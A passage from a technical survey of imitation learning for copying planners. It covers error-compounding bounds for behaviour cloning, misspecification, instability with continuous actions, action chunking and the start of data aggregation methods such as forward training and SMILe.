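$$p_t=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{t-1}+\varepsilon\,(1-p_{t-1}),\qquad p_0=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t=\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t}{2}.$$

Adding up $p_t$ over the rollout gives the expected number of steps with the switch in the wrong position.

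| Training error | Horizon | Mistakes if every input is correct | Expected mistakes in a rollout | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 75.9 | 400 |

Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the number of mistakes at the lower error rate, but the growth is slower at the higher rate because the chance of being wrong levels off at one half. Testing on held-out recordings would not reveal this growth, because their inputs are always correct.

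### Errors on the policy's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove a second bound, which depends on how much a single wrong action can cost. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the planner takes over straight after it. This is the recoverability of the task. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the policy's mistake rate on the states that it reaches itself. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^\star)+uT\varepsilon' .$$

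The proof compares a series of hybrid controllers. Hybrid $t$ lets the policy act for the first $t$ steps and the planner for the rest, so hybrid 0 is the planner and hybrid $T$ is the policy. Hybrids $t-1$ and $t$ differ only at step $t$, where one takes the planner's action and the other takes the policy's, in a state to which the policy has brought the system. If the two actions agree, the costs are equal. If they disagree, hybrid $t$ costs at most $u$ more. Adding the $T$ differences gives

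$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^\star)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\left[Q^\star_t(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t))-Q^\star_t(s_t,\pi^\star(s_t))\right]\le uT\varepsilon',$$

where $s_t$ is the state the policy reaches at step $t$, and $Q^\star_t(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ there and leaving all later steps to the planner.

In a wide lane, one wrong steering angle puts a car a few centimetres off centre, and the planner can bring it back within a few steps. If each such mistake adds at most 2 to the total cost, a policy with a mistake rate of 1% on the states it visits adds at most 2 over 100 steps. When the robot chooses the wrong corridor, even a perfect planner cannot undo the mistake, so $u$ is about $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

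A small $u$ is not enough by itself. In the switch example, a planner that knows the correct position would restore it at once, so $u=1$. But the policy's action differs from that planner's in 28.7% of the states it reaches over 100 steps, so $\varepsilon'=0.287$ and $uT\varepsilon'$ is 28.7, as in the table. Behaviour cloning reduces $\varepsilon$ but does not directly control $\varepsilon'$. Data aggregation targets $\varepsilon'$ by having the planner label the states that the policy has reached, but it would not help with the switch because the policy's input does not indicate which position is right.

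### Counting whole rollouts

These bounds long supported the view that errors grow quadratically under behaviour cloning and that querying the teacher on the learner's states fixes this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged that view in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They analysed how much worse than the teacher the learner performs after training on $n$ recorded rollouts, whereas earlier analyses assumed a given error per step.

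Their main result assumes that the planner is deterministic and that the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ contains an exact copy of it. Let the total cost of a rollout lie between 0 and $R$. The usual analysis of behaviour cloning gives an extra cost of order $RT\log|\Pi|/n$, which is quadratic in the horizon when each step can cost up to 1, since then $R=T$. For training with log loss, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability $1-\delta$

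$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^\star)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The separate factor of $T$ is gone. The extra cost grows linearly with the horizon if every step can add to it, but does not depend on the horizon if the total cost is capped, as in a game that is either won or lost.

The proof uses $\rho$, the probability that the policy and the planner disagree anywhere in a rollout. A rollout without a disagreement has the same cost as the planner's, and one with a disagreement has a cost at most $R$ higher, so the expected extra cost is at most $R\rho$. Crucially, $\rho$ is the same whether the policy or the planner is in control, because both take the same actions and pass through the same states until they first disagree. Recordings of the planner are therefore enough to estimate $\rho$, which removes distribution shift from the calculation.

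Log loss then keeps $\rho$ small. The log losses over a rollout sum to the negative log of the probability the policy assigns to the whole recorded action sequence. Minimising this sum is therefore maximum likelihood estimation on complete rollouts, and standard results for that method bound how far the policy's distribution over rollouts can be from the planner's.

The argument is easiest to follow when every candidate is deterministic. Log loss is then infinite for any candidate that disagrees with the recordings even once, and a candidate with disagreement probability $\rho$ survives $n$ recordings with probability $(1-\rho)^n$. With a million candidates and 1,000 recorded rollouts, it is 95% certain that no survivor has a $\rho$ above 1.7%. Over 100 steps, the extra cost is then at most 1.7. The older route treats the same 1.7% as an error per step and arrives at $T^2\varepsilon\approx170$,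 more than any rollout can cost. (Simply counting mistakes would leave the same survivors here. Log loss extends the argument to networks that output probabilities.)

Both calculations are correct. A training error of 1% over 100 steps may mean one mistake in every rollout, which makes $\rho$ 100%, or 100 mistakes in one rollout out of 100, which makes $\rho$ 1%. A bound based only on the average error per step has to allow for the first case.

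The result also depends on using one policy for all time steps. If each step has a separately trained policy, there is $T$ times as much to learn, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the quadratic rate returns. In that case, querying the planner on the policy's states does help if mistakes are easy to recover from. But nearly all applied work uses one network for all steps.

### Whether queries can improve the worst case

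For a shared policy, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can beat a rate of $T/n$ on every problem, even if it can query the planner along its own rollouts, it knows the system's dynamics and the recoverability is 1. Suppose, for example, that one rollout in $n$ starts in a special state and stays there, and that two candidate planners differ only in that state. After $n$ rollouts there is a 37% chance that the learner has never seen the special state, and so has never been able to query the planner there. It then has to guess between the candidates, and a wrong guess loses up to $T$ in each rollout that starts in that state.

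This is a worst case, and copying a planner often differs from it. The theorem covers queries only in states that a rollout has reached, whereas a planner with a simulator can be queried in any state, including the special one. Foster and colleagues also construct a problem in which a learner can identify the right policy after a few rollouts of any length by deliberately visiting an informative state. The planner never visits that state, and ordinary data aggregation does not direct the learner to it.

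The theorem also counts whole rollouts, while the computation a planner needs grows with the number of states it has to solve. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states instead, and proves that an interactive method which labels one state per round can beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. Counting states suits planners better because recording a planner for 100 steps takes 100 queries, whereas a policy can run for 100 steps with very little computation and send the planner a single state.

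### The Walker2d and BeamRider tests

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure, and on the Atari game BeamRider. The teacher in each was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The student had the same architecture but started from new random weights and learned with log loss from recorded rollouts of various lengths. The researchers scaled the rewards so that the teacher's total stayed about the same at every length. The student's shortfall did not grow with rollout length in Walker2d, and it shrank slightly in BeamRider. Because of the scaling, a constant shortfall corresponds to one that grows linearly in unscaled reward.

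In another test, the student had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and its shortfall did grow with the length of the sequence. The researchers attribute this to the task itself becoming more complex. The size of the teacher's weights, their rough measure of complexity, also rose with length.

These experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold, but they leave out the main difficulty of copying a planner. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could represent its teacher exactly. A network small enough to be useful may be unable to reproduce exactly a search that examines thousands of positions.

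### When no exact copy exists

Imitation is realisable if the policy class, the set of policies that can be learned, contains an exact copy of the planner, and misspecified if it does not. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) separates the error caused by misspecification from the errors caused by imperfect optimisation and limited data. More data or a better algorithm can reduce the optimisation and data errors, but the misspecification error remains unless the policy class changes. Misspecification can arise because the network is too small or because its input lacks something the planner uses, as the ChessBench policy's input lacked the earlier moves of the game.

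Misspecification can bring the quadratic term back. If even the best available policy has a training error of $\varepsilon_{\min}$, Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning that minimises the number of mistakes can have an extra cost of order

$$RT\left(\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}+\varepsilon_{\min}\right).$$

With $R=T$, a $T^2\varepsilon_{\min}$ term remains however many rollouts the planner records. Log loss keeps its guarantee if the best policy is close to the planner in a much stricter sense, but that measure of distance is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any action the planner takes.

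Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examine how log loss can favor the worse policy when the policy class does not contain the planner. Consider two policies over a horizon of 100 steps. Policy A copies the planner perfectly in 999 rollouts out of 1,000, and in the remaining one it gives each of the planner's actions a probability of only 5%. Policy B gives the planner's action a probability of 99.8% at every step of every rollout. A's log loss is about 300 in its one bad rollout, or 0.30 per rollout on average, and B's is 0.20 per rollout. Training therefore selects B, even though B departs from the planner in 18% of rollouts and A in only 0.1%. This happens because a bad rollout counts as one failure however many of its steps are wrong, while log loss adds a penalty for each of the 100 steps in A's bad rollout.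 If the class contained an exact copy of the planner, that copy would have a loss of zero and training would select it.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the distance between the distribution of a policy's rollouts and the distribution of the planner's. They prove that log loss can select a policy about $T$ times further from the planner than the best one in the class. No other loss that sums one term per step avoids this factor in general. The proof also covers some interactive methods, such as one that trains a separate policy for each step on the states that the earlier policies reach. The example used to prove this general result is rather delicate, though, because its best policy differs from the planner by only $2^{-T}$.

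The recordings contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that compares candidate policies in pairs on whole rollouts and comes within a constant factor of the best one, whatever the horizon. It is impractical for neural networks because it requires solving a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove most of the dependence on the horizon, even for a simple class of linear models.

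Querying the teacher does not remove the computational problem either. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues restate a lower bound for problems in which the states form a tree with about $2^T$ nodes. Even if the learner can ask for the teacher's expected return after any action in any state, in the worst case it still needs about as many queries, or as many simulated steps, as there are policies in the class. They then give a condition under which the misspecification error grows only linearly with the horizon. Roughly, at the states the teacher visits, the policy class must offer improvements almost as good as those from the best possible actions, even if it cannot match the teacher's actions.

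### What interaction adds when the policy is too small

In theoretical work from 2026, the case for querying the teacher depends less on the horizon than on what the student can represent. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) studied language models on arithmetic and mathematics problems. When the teacher was a further-trained version of the student's own starting model, a student trained on the teacher's recorded answers matched the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to score them, gave no further gain in accuracy or speed. When the recorded answers came from a much stronger model that the student could not copy, the student fell well short of that model.

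They prove that recorded answers can be insufficient in this way even when there is only one decision and errors cannot compound. The teacher may give too little probability to the answers the student can learn. Suppose a teacher multiplying large numbers uses a mental shortcut 99 times out of 100 and long multiplication once. A student that cannot learn the shortcut finds hardly any useful examples in the recordings. But if the student tries long multiplication on its own, the teacher can tell it that the answer is good.

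Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, reach a similar conclusion for problems with several steps. Their starting point is that a planner's value function, the expected return after each action, can be much simpler than its choices. For example, a planner may break ties by a complicated rule that doesn't affect the outcome. A policy that copies actions has to learn this rule, while one that learns values can ignore it. The following table shows which kinds of knowledge they found make efficient learning possible in general for multi-step problems.

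| What the learner's functions can represent exactly | Recordings only | Queries on the learner's own states |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for each step | no | no |
| The planner's value function | no | yes |
| The planner's policy | yes | yes |

A policy derived from a value function can safely ignore how the planner breaks ties only if training includes queries to the planner. Suppose two roads to a junction are equally good and the planner always takes the left one. The policy rates them equally, so it takes the right one half the time. It then reaches the junction from a side that appears in none of the recordings and has to guess where to turn. More recordings of the planner would not help, since they all show the left road, but a single query from the other side would provide the correct turn.

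Viano and colleagues propose OVI, which trains the policy one time step at a time. It runs the policy learned so far, collects the states reached at the next step and queries the planner for its action in each. It then alternates between finding the value function, within a given class, that gives the planner's actions the largest advantage over the policy's and shifting the policy towards actions with high values under this function. The resulting policy does nearly as well as the planner under every value function in the class, including the true one.

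Viano and colleagues tested a simplified version, with one policy for all steps, on four standard control tasks. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the students had 2 to 64 units per layer. With 64 units, behaviour cloning and data aggregation both did well. Both got worse as the student shrank, while OVI still performed well with two units per layer. Data aggregation, which trains the student on the teacher's actions in states the student itself reaches, therefore did not make up for a student too small to reproduce those actions.

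OVI has to infer the values because its learner receives no rewards. A planner can often provide them directly, as it does for the Q-loss of Ghezzi and colleagues. Foster and colleagues had already constructed problems in which such values help enormously, but only if the learner receives them for states it has reached itself, rather than for states in recordings of the planner.

### A planner that sometimes slips

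Interaction can also matter when an exact copy exists but the recordings contain the planner's errors. A search with a small budget sometimes returns a poor move, and an optimiser may stop before it has converged. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this with a teacher that follows a good policy but takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each step. The student has to match the good policy, not the random actions.

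If the student learns only from recordings of a noisy teacher that slips with probability $\eta$ at each step, the number of rollouts needed grows in the worst case like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the horizon. The worst case occurs when every slip leads to states that the good policy would never visit, so only rollouts without slips show what that policy does near the end. With slips in 5% of steps, only 0.6% of rollouts have no slips at a horizon of 100. The factor $(1-\eta)^{-T}$ is then about 170, and it exceeds 28,000 at a horizon of 200. If the student can instead query the noisy teacher in the states the student reaches, and the noise is known, the number of rollouts grows only with the square of the horizon, because the student can visit the important states without slipping and average out the noise over repeated answers. The problem is also much easier when the planner recovers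 quickly from its slips, since even its noisy rollouts stay near the good ones.

Most of these results count each action as either right or wrong, which suits discrete actions such as chess moves better than continuous ones such as steering angles. A network almost never reproduces a steering angle exactly, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that these small deviations can grow exponentially with the horizon.

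## Continuous actions, stability and action chunks

If the planner turns the wheel 2 degrees to the left and the policy turns it 2.01, the bounds of Ross and colleagues count this as a mistake, just like steering into the verge. The policy's mistake rate is then close to 100% however well it drives, and the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is too large to rule out even the highest possible cost.

More data may not be enough for a policy to match continuous actions exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, considers a learner that is given only an unknown function's values at $n$ random points and the fact that the function is never steeper than 1. The learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function, but in the worst case it can't be expected to match it exactly anywhere between the samples, because the function can take a range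 of values there. The log-loss guarantee of Foster and colleagues needs the policy to reproduce most rollouts exactly, so it fails for the same reason. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but it adds a rounding error to each action, and that error can also grow during the rollout.

With real-valued actions, the cost therefore depends on the size of each error and on whether the system damps it or amplifies it.

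### Exponential incremental stability

A system is exponentially incrementally stable if the effect of any disturbance fades at a steady rate, after some limited growth at the start. To state this exactly, take two runs of the same system, with states $s_t$ and $s'_t$ and actions $a_t$ and $a'_t$. The distance between them has to satisfy

$$\lVert s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\lambda^{t}\lVert s_1-s'_1\rVert+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\lambda^{t-k}\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert$$

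for every pair of starting states and every pair of action sequences. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast differences fade, and $C\ge1$ limits how much they can grow first. The system $s_{t+1}=0.8s_t+a_t$ satisfies the condition with $C=1$ and $\lambda=0.8$. If one action moves its state by 0.01, only about 0.001 of that is left ten steps later.

The same system can be stable or unstable depending on what chooses the actions. It is open-loop stable if the condition holds when the actions come from a fixed list. It is closed-loop stable under a planner if the condition holds when the planner chooses the actions, with $a_k$ and $a'_k$ as disturbances added to them. A car with its wheel held straight doesn't return to the centre of the lane, but a car steered by a good planner does.

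How well a copy performs depends on whether the system is stable under the copy. If it is, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the extra cost of a rollout is at most

$$\frac{C\,(2+L)}{1-\lambda}$$

times the policy's training error, summed over the steps. Here $L$ is the most that the policy's action can change per unit of change in the state, and the cost of a step changes by at most 1 per unit of state or action. This factor doesn't depend on the horizon. Stability under the planner does not guarantee stability under the copy, however, even when the copy is very accurate on the planner's states.

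### A more accurate copy that diverges

The following system has one state variable and is unstable without a controller:

$$s_{t+1}=1.2\,s_t+a_t .$$

The planner sets $a_t=-0.7s_t$, which halves the state's distance from zero at every step. Each rollout starts at 0.01 and lasts 100 steps. The table compares the planner with three imperfect copies. The error in the third column is the squared difference between the copy's action and the planner's, summed over the states the planner visits.

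| Controller | Next state | Total squared training error | State after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, $a=-0.7s$ | $0.5s$ | 0 | 0 |
| Constant offset, $a=-0.7s+0.01$ | $0.5s+0.01$ | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Weak gain, $a=-0.25s$ | $0.95s$ | 0.00003 | 0.00006 |
| Weaker gain, $a=-0.15s$ | $1.05s$ | 0.00004 | 1.3 |

The copy with the constant offset has by far the largest training error but does little harm, since the state settles at 0.02. The copy with a gain of $-0.15$ has about 250 times less training error, but its state grows 131-fold. Over 200 steps, the state would reach 173.

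The weak gain adds little to the training error because the planner quickly brings the state close to zero. After ten steps the state is about 0.00001, and every copy without an offset outputs almost nothing there. The last copy's error is 0.55 times the state, so it is tiny on the recordings and grows as the copy drifts away from them. The boundary between success and failure is at a gain of $-0.2$, which cannot be found from the training error.

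Fitting a straight line to these records would recover the gain of $-0.7$ exactly, so the example shows only that a small training error does not rule out divergence. Simchowitz and colleagues answer the harder question of whether a better learning method could avoid divergence in the worst case.

### Exponential lower bounds

The analysis covers methods that learn only from recordings of the teacher. These include behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning and any form of inverse reinforcement learning that doesn't run the system again. In every case studied, the teacher is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable under it.

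| System without a controller | States in the recordings | Policies allowed | Ratio of extra cost to training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Narrow | Smooth and deterministic | At least of order $1.05^T$ in the worst case |
| Possibly unstable | Narrow | Any | At least of order $2^T$ in the worst case |
| Possibly unstable | Well spread at every step | Smooth and deterministic | At most of order $T$ |

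The lower bounds eventually stop growing because the cost per step is bounded. At a rate of $2^T$, an error of one millionth grows to about one within 20 steps.

The first lower bound also covers policies that add random noise, provided the noise is the same in every state. It holds even if the learner knows the cost function. The second holds for policies that are random, abrupt or based on the whole history, but it needs a system with many state variables. The number grows with the logarithm of the horizon and is 43 for 100 steps.

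The last row of the table describes the solution. If the teacher's states have a smooth, sufficiently broad distribution at every step, a policy with low training error must also match how the teacher's action changes from one state to the next. In the one-variable example, suppose the rollouts start anywhere between $-1$ and $1$. The copy with a gain of $-0.15$ now has an average total squared error of 0.13, while the copy with the offset still has 0.01, so the training error ranks them correctly. A planner that keeps pulling the system back to the same path does not produce such a broad distribution by itself, but noise injection can spread its states out.

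Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on the stable system from their proof. As training went on, the errors of ordinary behaviour cloning shrank on held-out recordings but grew in rollouts. In the long run, random actions kept the state closer to its target than any of the learned policies did, because the system settles unless something disturbs it systematically. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and carrying out four or eight predicted actions at a time improved them further.

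### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof for stable systems uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. With one choice of the proof's constants, each system has a state $(p,q)$ and two actions $(a_p,a_q)$, and evolves as follows.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next $p$ | $1.2p+0.3q+a_p$ | $-0.95p+0.3q+a_p$ |
| Next $q$ | $-0.3p+0.6q+a_q$ | $0.6q+a_q$ |
| Planner's $a_p$ | $-1.2p-0.3q$ | $0.95p-0.3q$ |
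| Planner's $a_q$ | $0.3p$ | $0$ |

Under its own planner, each system moves to $p=0$ in one step and then shrinks $q$ by 40% per step. If the recordings start at $p=0$, then $p$ stays at zero and both planners output $a_p=-0.3q$ and $a_q=0$, so the two systems produce identical recordings.

A learner that copies them must still choose how to respond when $p$ is not zero. Suppose it sets $a_p=gp-0.3q$. System 1 then multiplies $p$ by $1.2+g$ at each step, and system 2 multiplies it by $g-0.95$. System 1 is stable only if $g$ is between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$, and system 2 only if $g$ is between $-0.05$ and $1.95$, so no value of $g$ stabilizes both. The best compromise, $g=-0.125$, makes the magnitude of $p$ grow by 7.5% per step in either system, or nearly 1,400-fold over 100 steps.

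Both systems are stable if the controller does nothing. In system 1, a positive $p$ pushes $q$ down, and the lower $q$ then pulls $p$ back. The copied action $-0.3q$ cancels that pull, so imitation destabilises the system.

The argument also requires an initial error for the system to amplify. In the full proof, half of the rollouts start in a different region, where the planner's first action follows a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. The learner's error there makes $p$ slightly nonzero. The planner makes no such error, so $p$ is always zero in its recordings. The argument extends from linear policies to smooth ones because a smooth function is nearly linear close to a point.

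An abrupt or random policy can sometimes avoid this problem. In a simpler version with one state variable, the learner knows how strongly the system amplifies a deviation but not whether it also flips the sign. A policy that guesses the sign at random has a one-in-two chance of cancelling the deviation completely at each step, so the chance of ten wrong guesses in a row is about one in a thousand, but each wrong guess makes the deviation larger. A policy with memory does better, since it can work out the sign from one observed step. Abruptness or randomness may partly explain why diffusion policies did better in the tests, even though the teacher there had only one answer in each state.

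### The planner's model and queries

These lower bounds assume that the learner doesn't know the dynamics and cannot query the teacher. Someone who owns a planner can avoid both restrictions. In the example of the two systems, one query at $p=1$, $q=0$ distinguishes them, because one planner returns $a_p=-1.2$ and the other $0.95$. The planner's model is also enough, since an engineer can use it to calculate the growth factor $1.2+g$ before the policy runs. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner who knows the dynamics can avoid the exponential growth by considering only policies that stabilise the system, although searching for them may take a lot of computation.

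The model can also be used to train the policy on the consequences of its actions. *A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions* (2025) assumes known dynamics and aims to keep the policy's trajectory close to the teacher's, even when the policy acts on noisy measurements. In the one-variable example, the copy with a gain of $-0.15$ ends at 0.016 after ten simulated steps, while the planner ends at 0.00001. The copy's error is much easier to see in this simulation than in its individual actions.

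The model may differ from the real system, but a serious difference would usually make the planner fail too. For example, the planner for system 1 would multiply $p$ by $-2.15$ at every step if it were used in system 2. Small differences are a bigger problem for the copy than for the planner, because a planner that halves every deviation can tolerate some model error, while a copy that shrinks deviations by only 1% per step can tolerate almost none.

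### Why action chunks can restore stability

An action chunk is a sequence of actions that the policy predicts from one state and carries out without observing the state in between. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that almost all large robot policies now use chunks. MPC, by contrast, replans at every step.

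Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunks can prevent exponential growth if the system is open-loop stable. The chunk has to be longer than a threshold of the form

$$\frac{\log\big(\mathrm{poly}(L,C)\big)}{\log(1/\lambda)},$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(L,C)$ is a polynomial in the policy's steepness and the stability constant. Beyond that length, the total squared deviation from the teacher's trajectory is at most a constant times the squared training error, whatever the horizon. The policy must have learned chunks that would stabilise some imagined system, but that system does not have to resemble the real one.

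For example, in the stable system $s_{t+1}=0.8s_t+a_t$, a faulty policy that outputs $a=0.25s$ multiplies the state by 1.05 per step if it acts on every new state. Suppose it instead predicts chunks, falsely assuming that the state will shrink to 55% of its value at each step. The first action in a chunk is then $0.25s$, and each later action is 55% of the one before. The table gives the factor by which the state changes over ten steps. The last column applies the same assumption to the unstable system above, where the policy outputs $a=-0.15s$.

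| Actions per chunk | Stable system | Unstable system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 3.71 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 4.76 |

Within a chunk, the policy can't react to the deviation it is causing. Its actions fade as planned, and in the stable system the deviation then dies away by itself. In the unstable system the deviation grows uncorrected, so longer chunks make it worse.

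The theorem applies only if the policy carries out the chunk, because predicting ten actions and using only the first leaves the unstable loop in place. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. The teacher was a deterministic network that saw the full state, and each student learned from 100 of its rollouts. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions predicted made much less difference. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure that is not open-loop stable, chunks made performance far worse.

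Zhang and colleagues argue that many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only sets target positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by adding a small error to one action and replaying the remaining actions unchanged. In most states, the measurement was too weak or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, the error grew more often than it shrank. At the median rate, the error would grow by about 24% over 24 steps in human demonstrations of moving a can, and by about 50% in a task with a square nut.

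These results weaken the case that stability explains the success of chunks on robot arms. They do not refute the theorem, because the error grew mostly in the first few steps and the constant $C$ allows some growth before the decay. Goyal also found that letting the policy replan at every step after the error rarely turned growth into clear decay.

### Delays, memory and ensembles

Two studies from August 2026 offer other explanations. Lazzati and colleagues compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. If chunks help because they reduce the number of separate decisions, delayed policies should not have the same benefit. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, delayed policies did better than chunks. The table gives success rates for the best delay or chunk length.

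| Tasks | New observation every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Ensemble of chunked policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 41.5% |
| Tool hanging | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

Action chunks help partly because of how people move. On Libero-90, the demonstrator's action was easiest to predict from the observation ten steps, or half a second, earlier. When opening a drawer, for example, people paused with the hand at the handle before pulling. A policy given only the current image has no record of how long it has waited, so at each step it assigns some probability to waiting and some to pulling. A delayed or chunked policy can reproduce the pause. But this accounts for only part of the benefit, since across the 90 tasks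 the gain from chunks had little correlation with how much the delay improved prediction.

Delayed policies, which base each action on an earlier state, can also reduce compounding error, because the policy has drifted less at earlier states and they more closely resemble the training data. For smooth deterministic systems, Lazzati and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound for delayed policies as for chunked ones.

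Fixed delays did worse than chunks on the last three tasks, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to an ensemble effect. A policy trained on chunks of 20 actions learns to predict each action from 20 different earlier observations, so it acts somewhat like 20 separate predictors whose errors partly cancel. To test this, they ran the chunked policy with a new random delay at every step, so that it used all these predictors without carrying out a chunk. Random delays did nearly as well as chunks in simulation, and as well or better on three tasks with a real robot arm. Training several networks and combining them worked better still.

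The other study, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), varied the teacher. One teacher was a script for assembling a table leg whose actions depended only on the current and previous states, both of which the policy could see. Policies trained on at least 200 of its demonstrations did best when they replanned at every step. Adding pauses of hidden length, a hidden plan and repeated alignment movements to the script made longer chunks better again. Three other tasks showed the same contrast between human teachers and teachers without memory.

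Giving the policy a longer history removed most of the need for chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with hidden behaviour, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and replanned after fewer than four steps reached 93.2%. The best policy with two frames used chunks of six and reached 90.6%. On a real robot shaking a single pill out of a bottle, the best result rose from 75% with two frames and chunks of eight to 90% with eight frames and chunks of two, though each figure comes from only 20 trials.

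With only 100 demonstrations, chunks of four worked best even for the teacher without hidden behaviour. Zeng and colleagues therefore suspect that Zhang and colleagues saw a benefit from chunking because they used so little data. They also suggest that discarding the teacher's failed runs, about 30% of the total, may have made the remaining demonstrations depend on history. Lazzati and colleagues had only 50 demonstrations per task on Libero, so the two August studies are compatible if the ensemble effect and the control of compounding error matter most when data are scarce. Neither study varied the amount of data and the ensemble effect together.

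### Chunks when the teacher is a planner

Unlike a human demonstrator, a planner has no reaction time and does not hesitate before pulling a drawer. If it always starts from the same guess and makes no random choices, its action depends only on the state it receives. A policy that sees the same state then has no human delays to imitate. An engineer can usually record far more than 200 rollouts from a planner, and with that much data, the results of Zeng and colleagues favour replanning at every step.

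Many planners have a memory because they are warm-started: each optimisation begins from the previous solution, shifted forward by one step. The starting guess affects only the solve time if the problem is convex and the solver runs to convergence, but if there are several local solutions, it can determine which one the planner finds. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports that starting from random action sequences often leads to worse solutions.

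Suppose a warm-started planner approaches an obstacle and finds a way round on the left. It then keeps improving that plan, so it stays on the left. In another run, it reaches the same position with a plan to pass on the right. The two recordings contain opposite actions for the same state because the state doesn't include the previous plan, which is much like the hidden plan that Zeng and colleagues gave their scripted teacher. A policy given only the state may switch sides at every step, but carrying out a chunk of actions commits it to one side for a while.

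The owner of the planner can also prevent the ambiguity by making each label depend only on the state. The planner can solve every state from the same fixed initial guess, or from several guesses and keep the solution with the lowest objective value. This takes more computation per planner query. Another option is to give the policy the previous plan as an input. However, the policy's own previous plan may be wrong, and a policy that has learned to continue the previous plan will preserve the error.

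The ensemble effect concerns the learner, so it could appear with any teacher. Neither August study copied an optimiser, and the benefit may well be smaller when a planner supplies plenty of consistent data. An explicit ensemble also runs several networks, which uses up some of the time that copying the planner was meant to save.

The stability effect depends on the system, and an engineer can test for it in advance by using the planner's model to disturb one action and replay the rest of the plan. If the disturbance fades, action chunks are a reasonable safeguard, and the planner's recorded plans can serve as training targets. These targets differ slightly from those in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which uses the actions the teacher goes on to take, because a planner often revises its later actions when it solves again. If the disturbance grows, as it does for a rod balanced on a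 cart, the policy needs to observe the state as often as it can.

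## Data aggregation

Data aggregation is a more direct remedy for distribution shift, and it works because a planner can be run from any state. The engineer runs the policy, records the states it reaches, and runs the planner from those states to find the actions it would have chosen. The engineer then adds these actions to the recordings and retrains the policy. The best-known version, DAgger, dates from 2011 and grew out of two less practical methods.

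### Forward training and SMILe

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) introduced both earlier methods. The first, forward training, trains a separate policy for each time step. The policy for step 1 learns the planner's actions in the starting states. To train the policy for step 2, the engineer runs the first policy for one step from many new starting states and queries the planner in the resulting states. The third policy learns from the states that the first two lead to, and so on up to step $T$. Each policy therefore acts on the same distribution of states it learned from. If the first policy steers a car slightly too far to the right, the training data for the second include positions right of centre, along with the planner's actions for steering back.

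Forward training removes the shift completely, but it has to train a separate policy for each of the $T$ steps, in order. If training stops early, the controller has no policy for the remaining steps. A car that chooses 50 actions per second would need 3,000 networks for one minute of driving, and a task with no fixed end would need an unlimited number.

The second method, SMILe, uses one controller for all time steps, but this controller picks at random among several policies. It starts as the planner $\pi^\star$ itself. In round $n$, a new policy $\hat\pi_n$ learns the planner's actions in the states that the current mixture $\pi_{n-1}$ reaches, and then takes over a small part of the planner's share:

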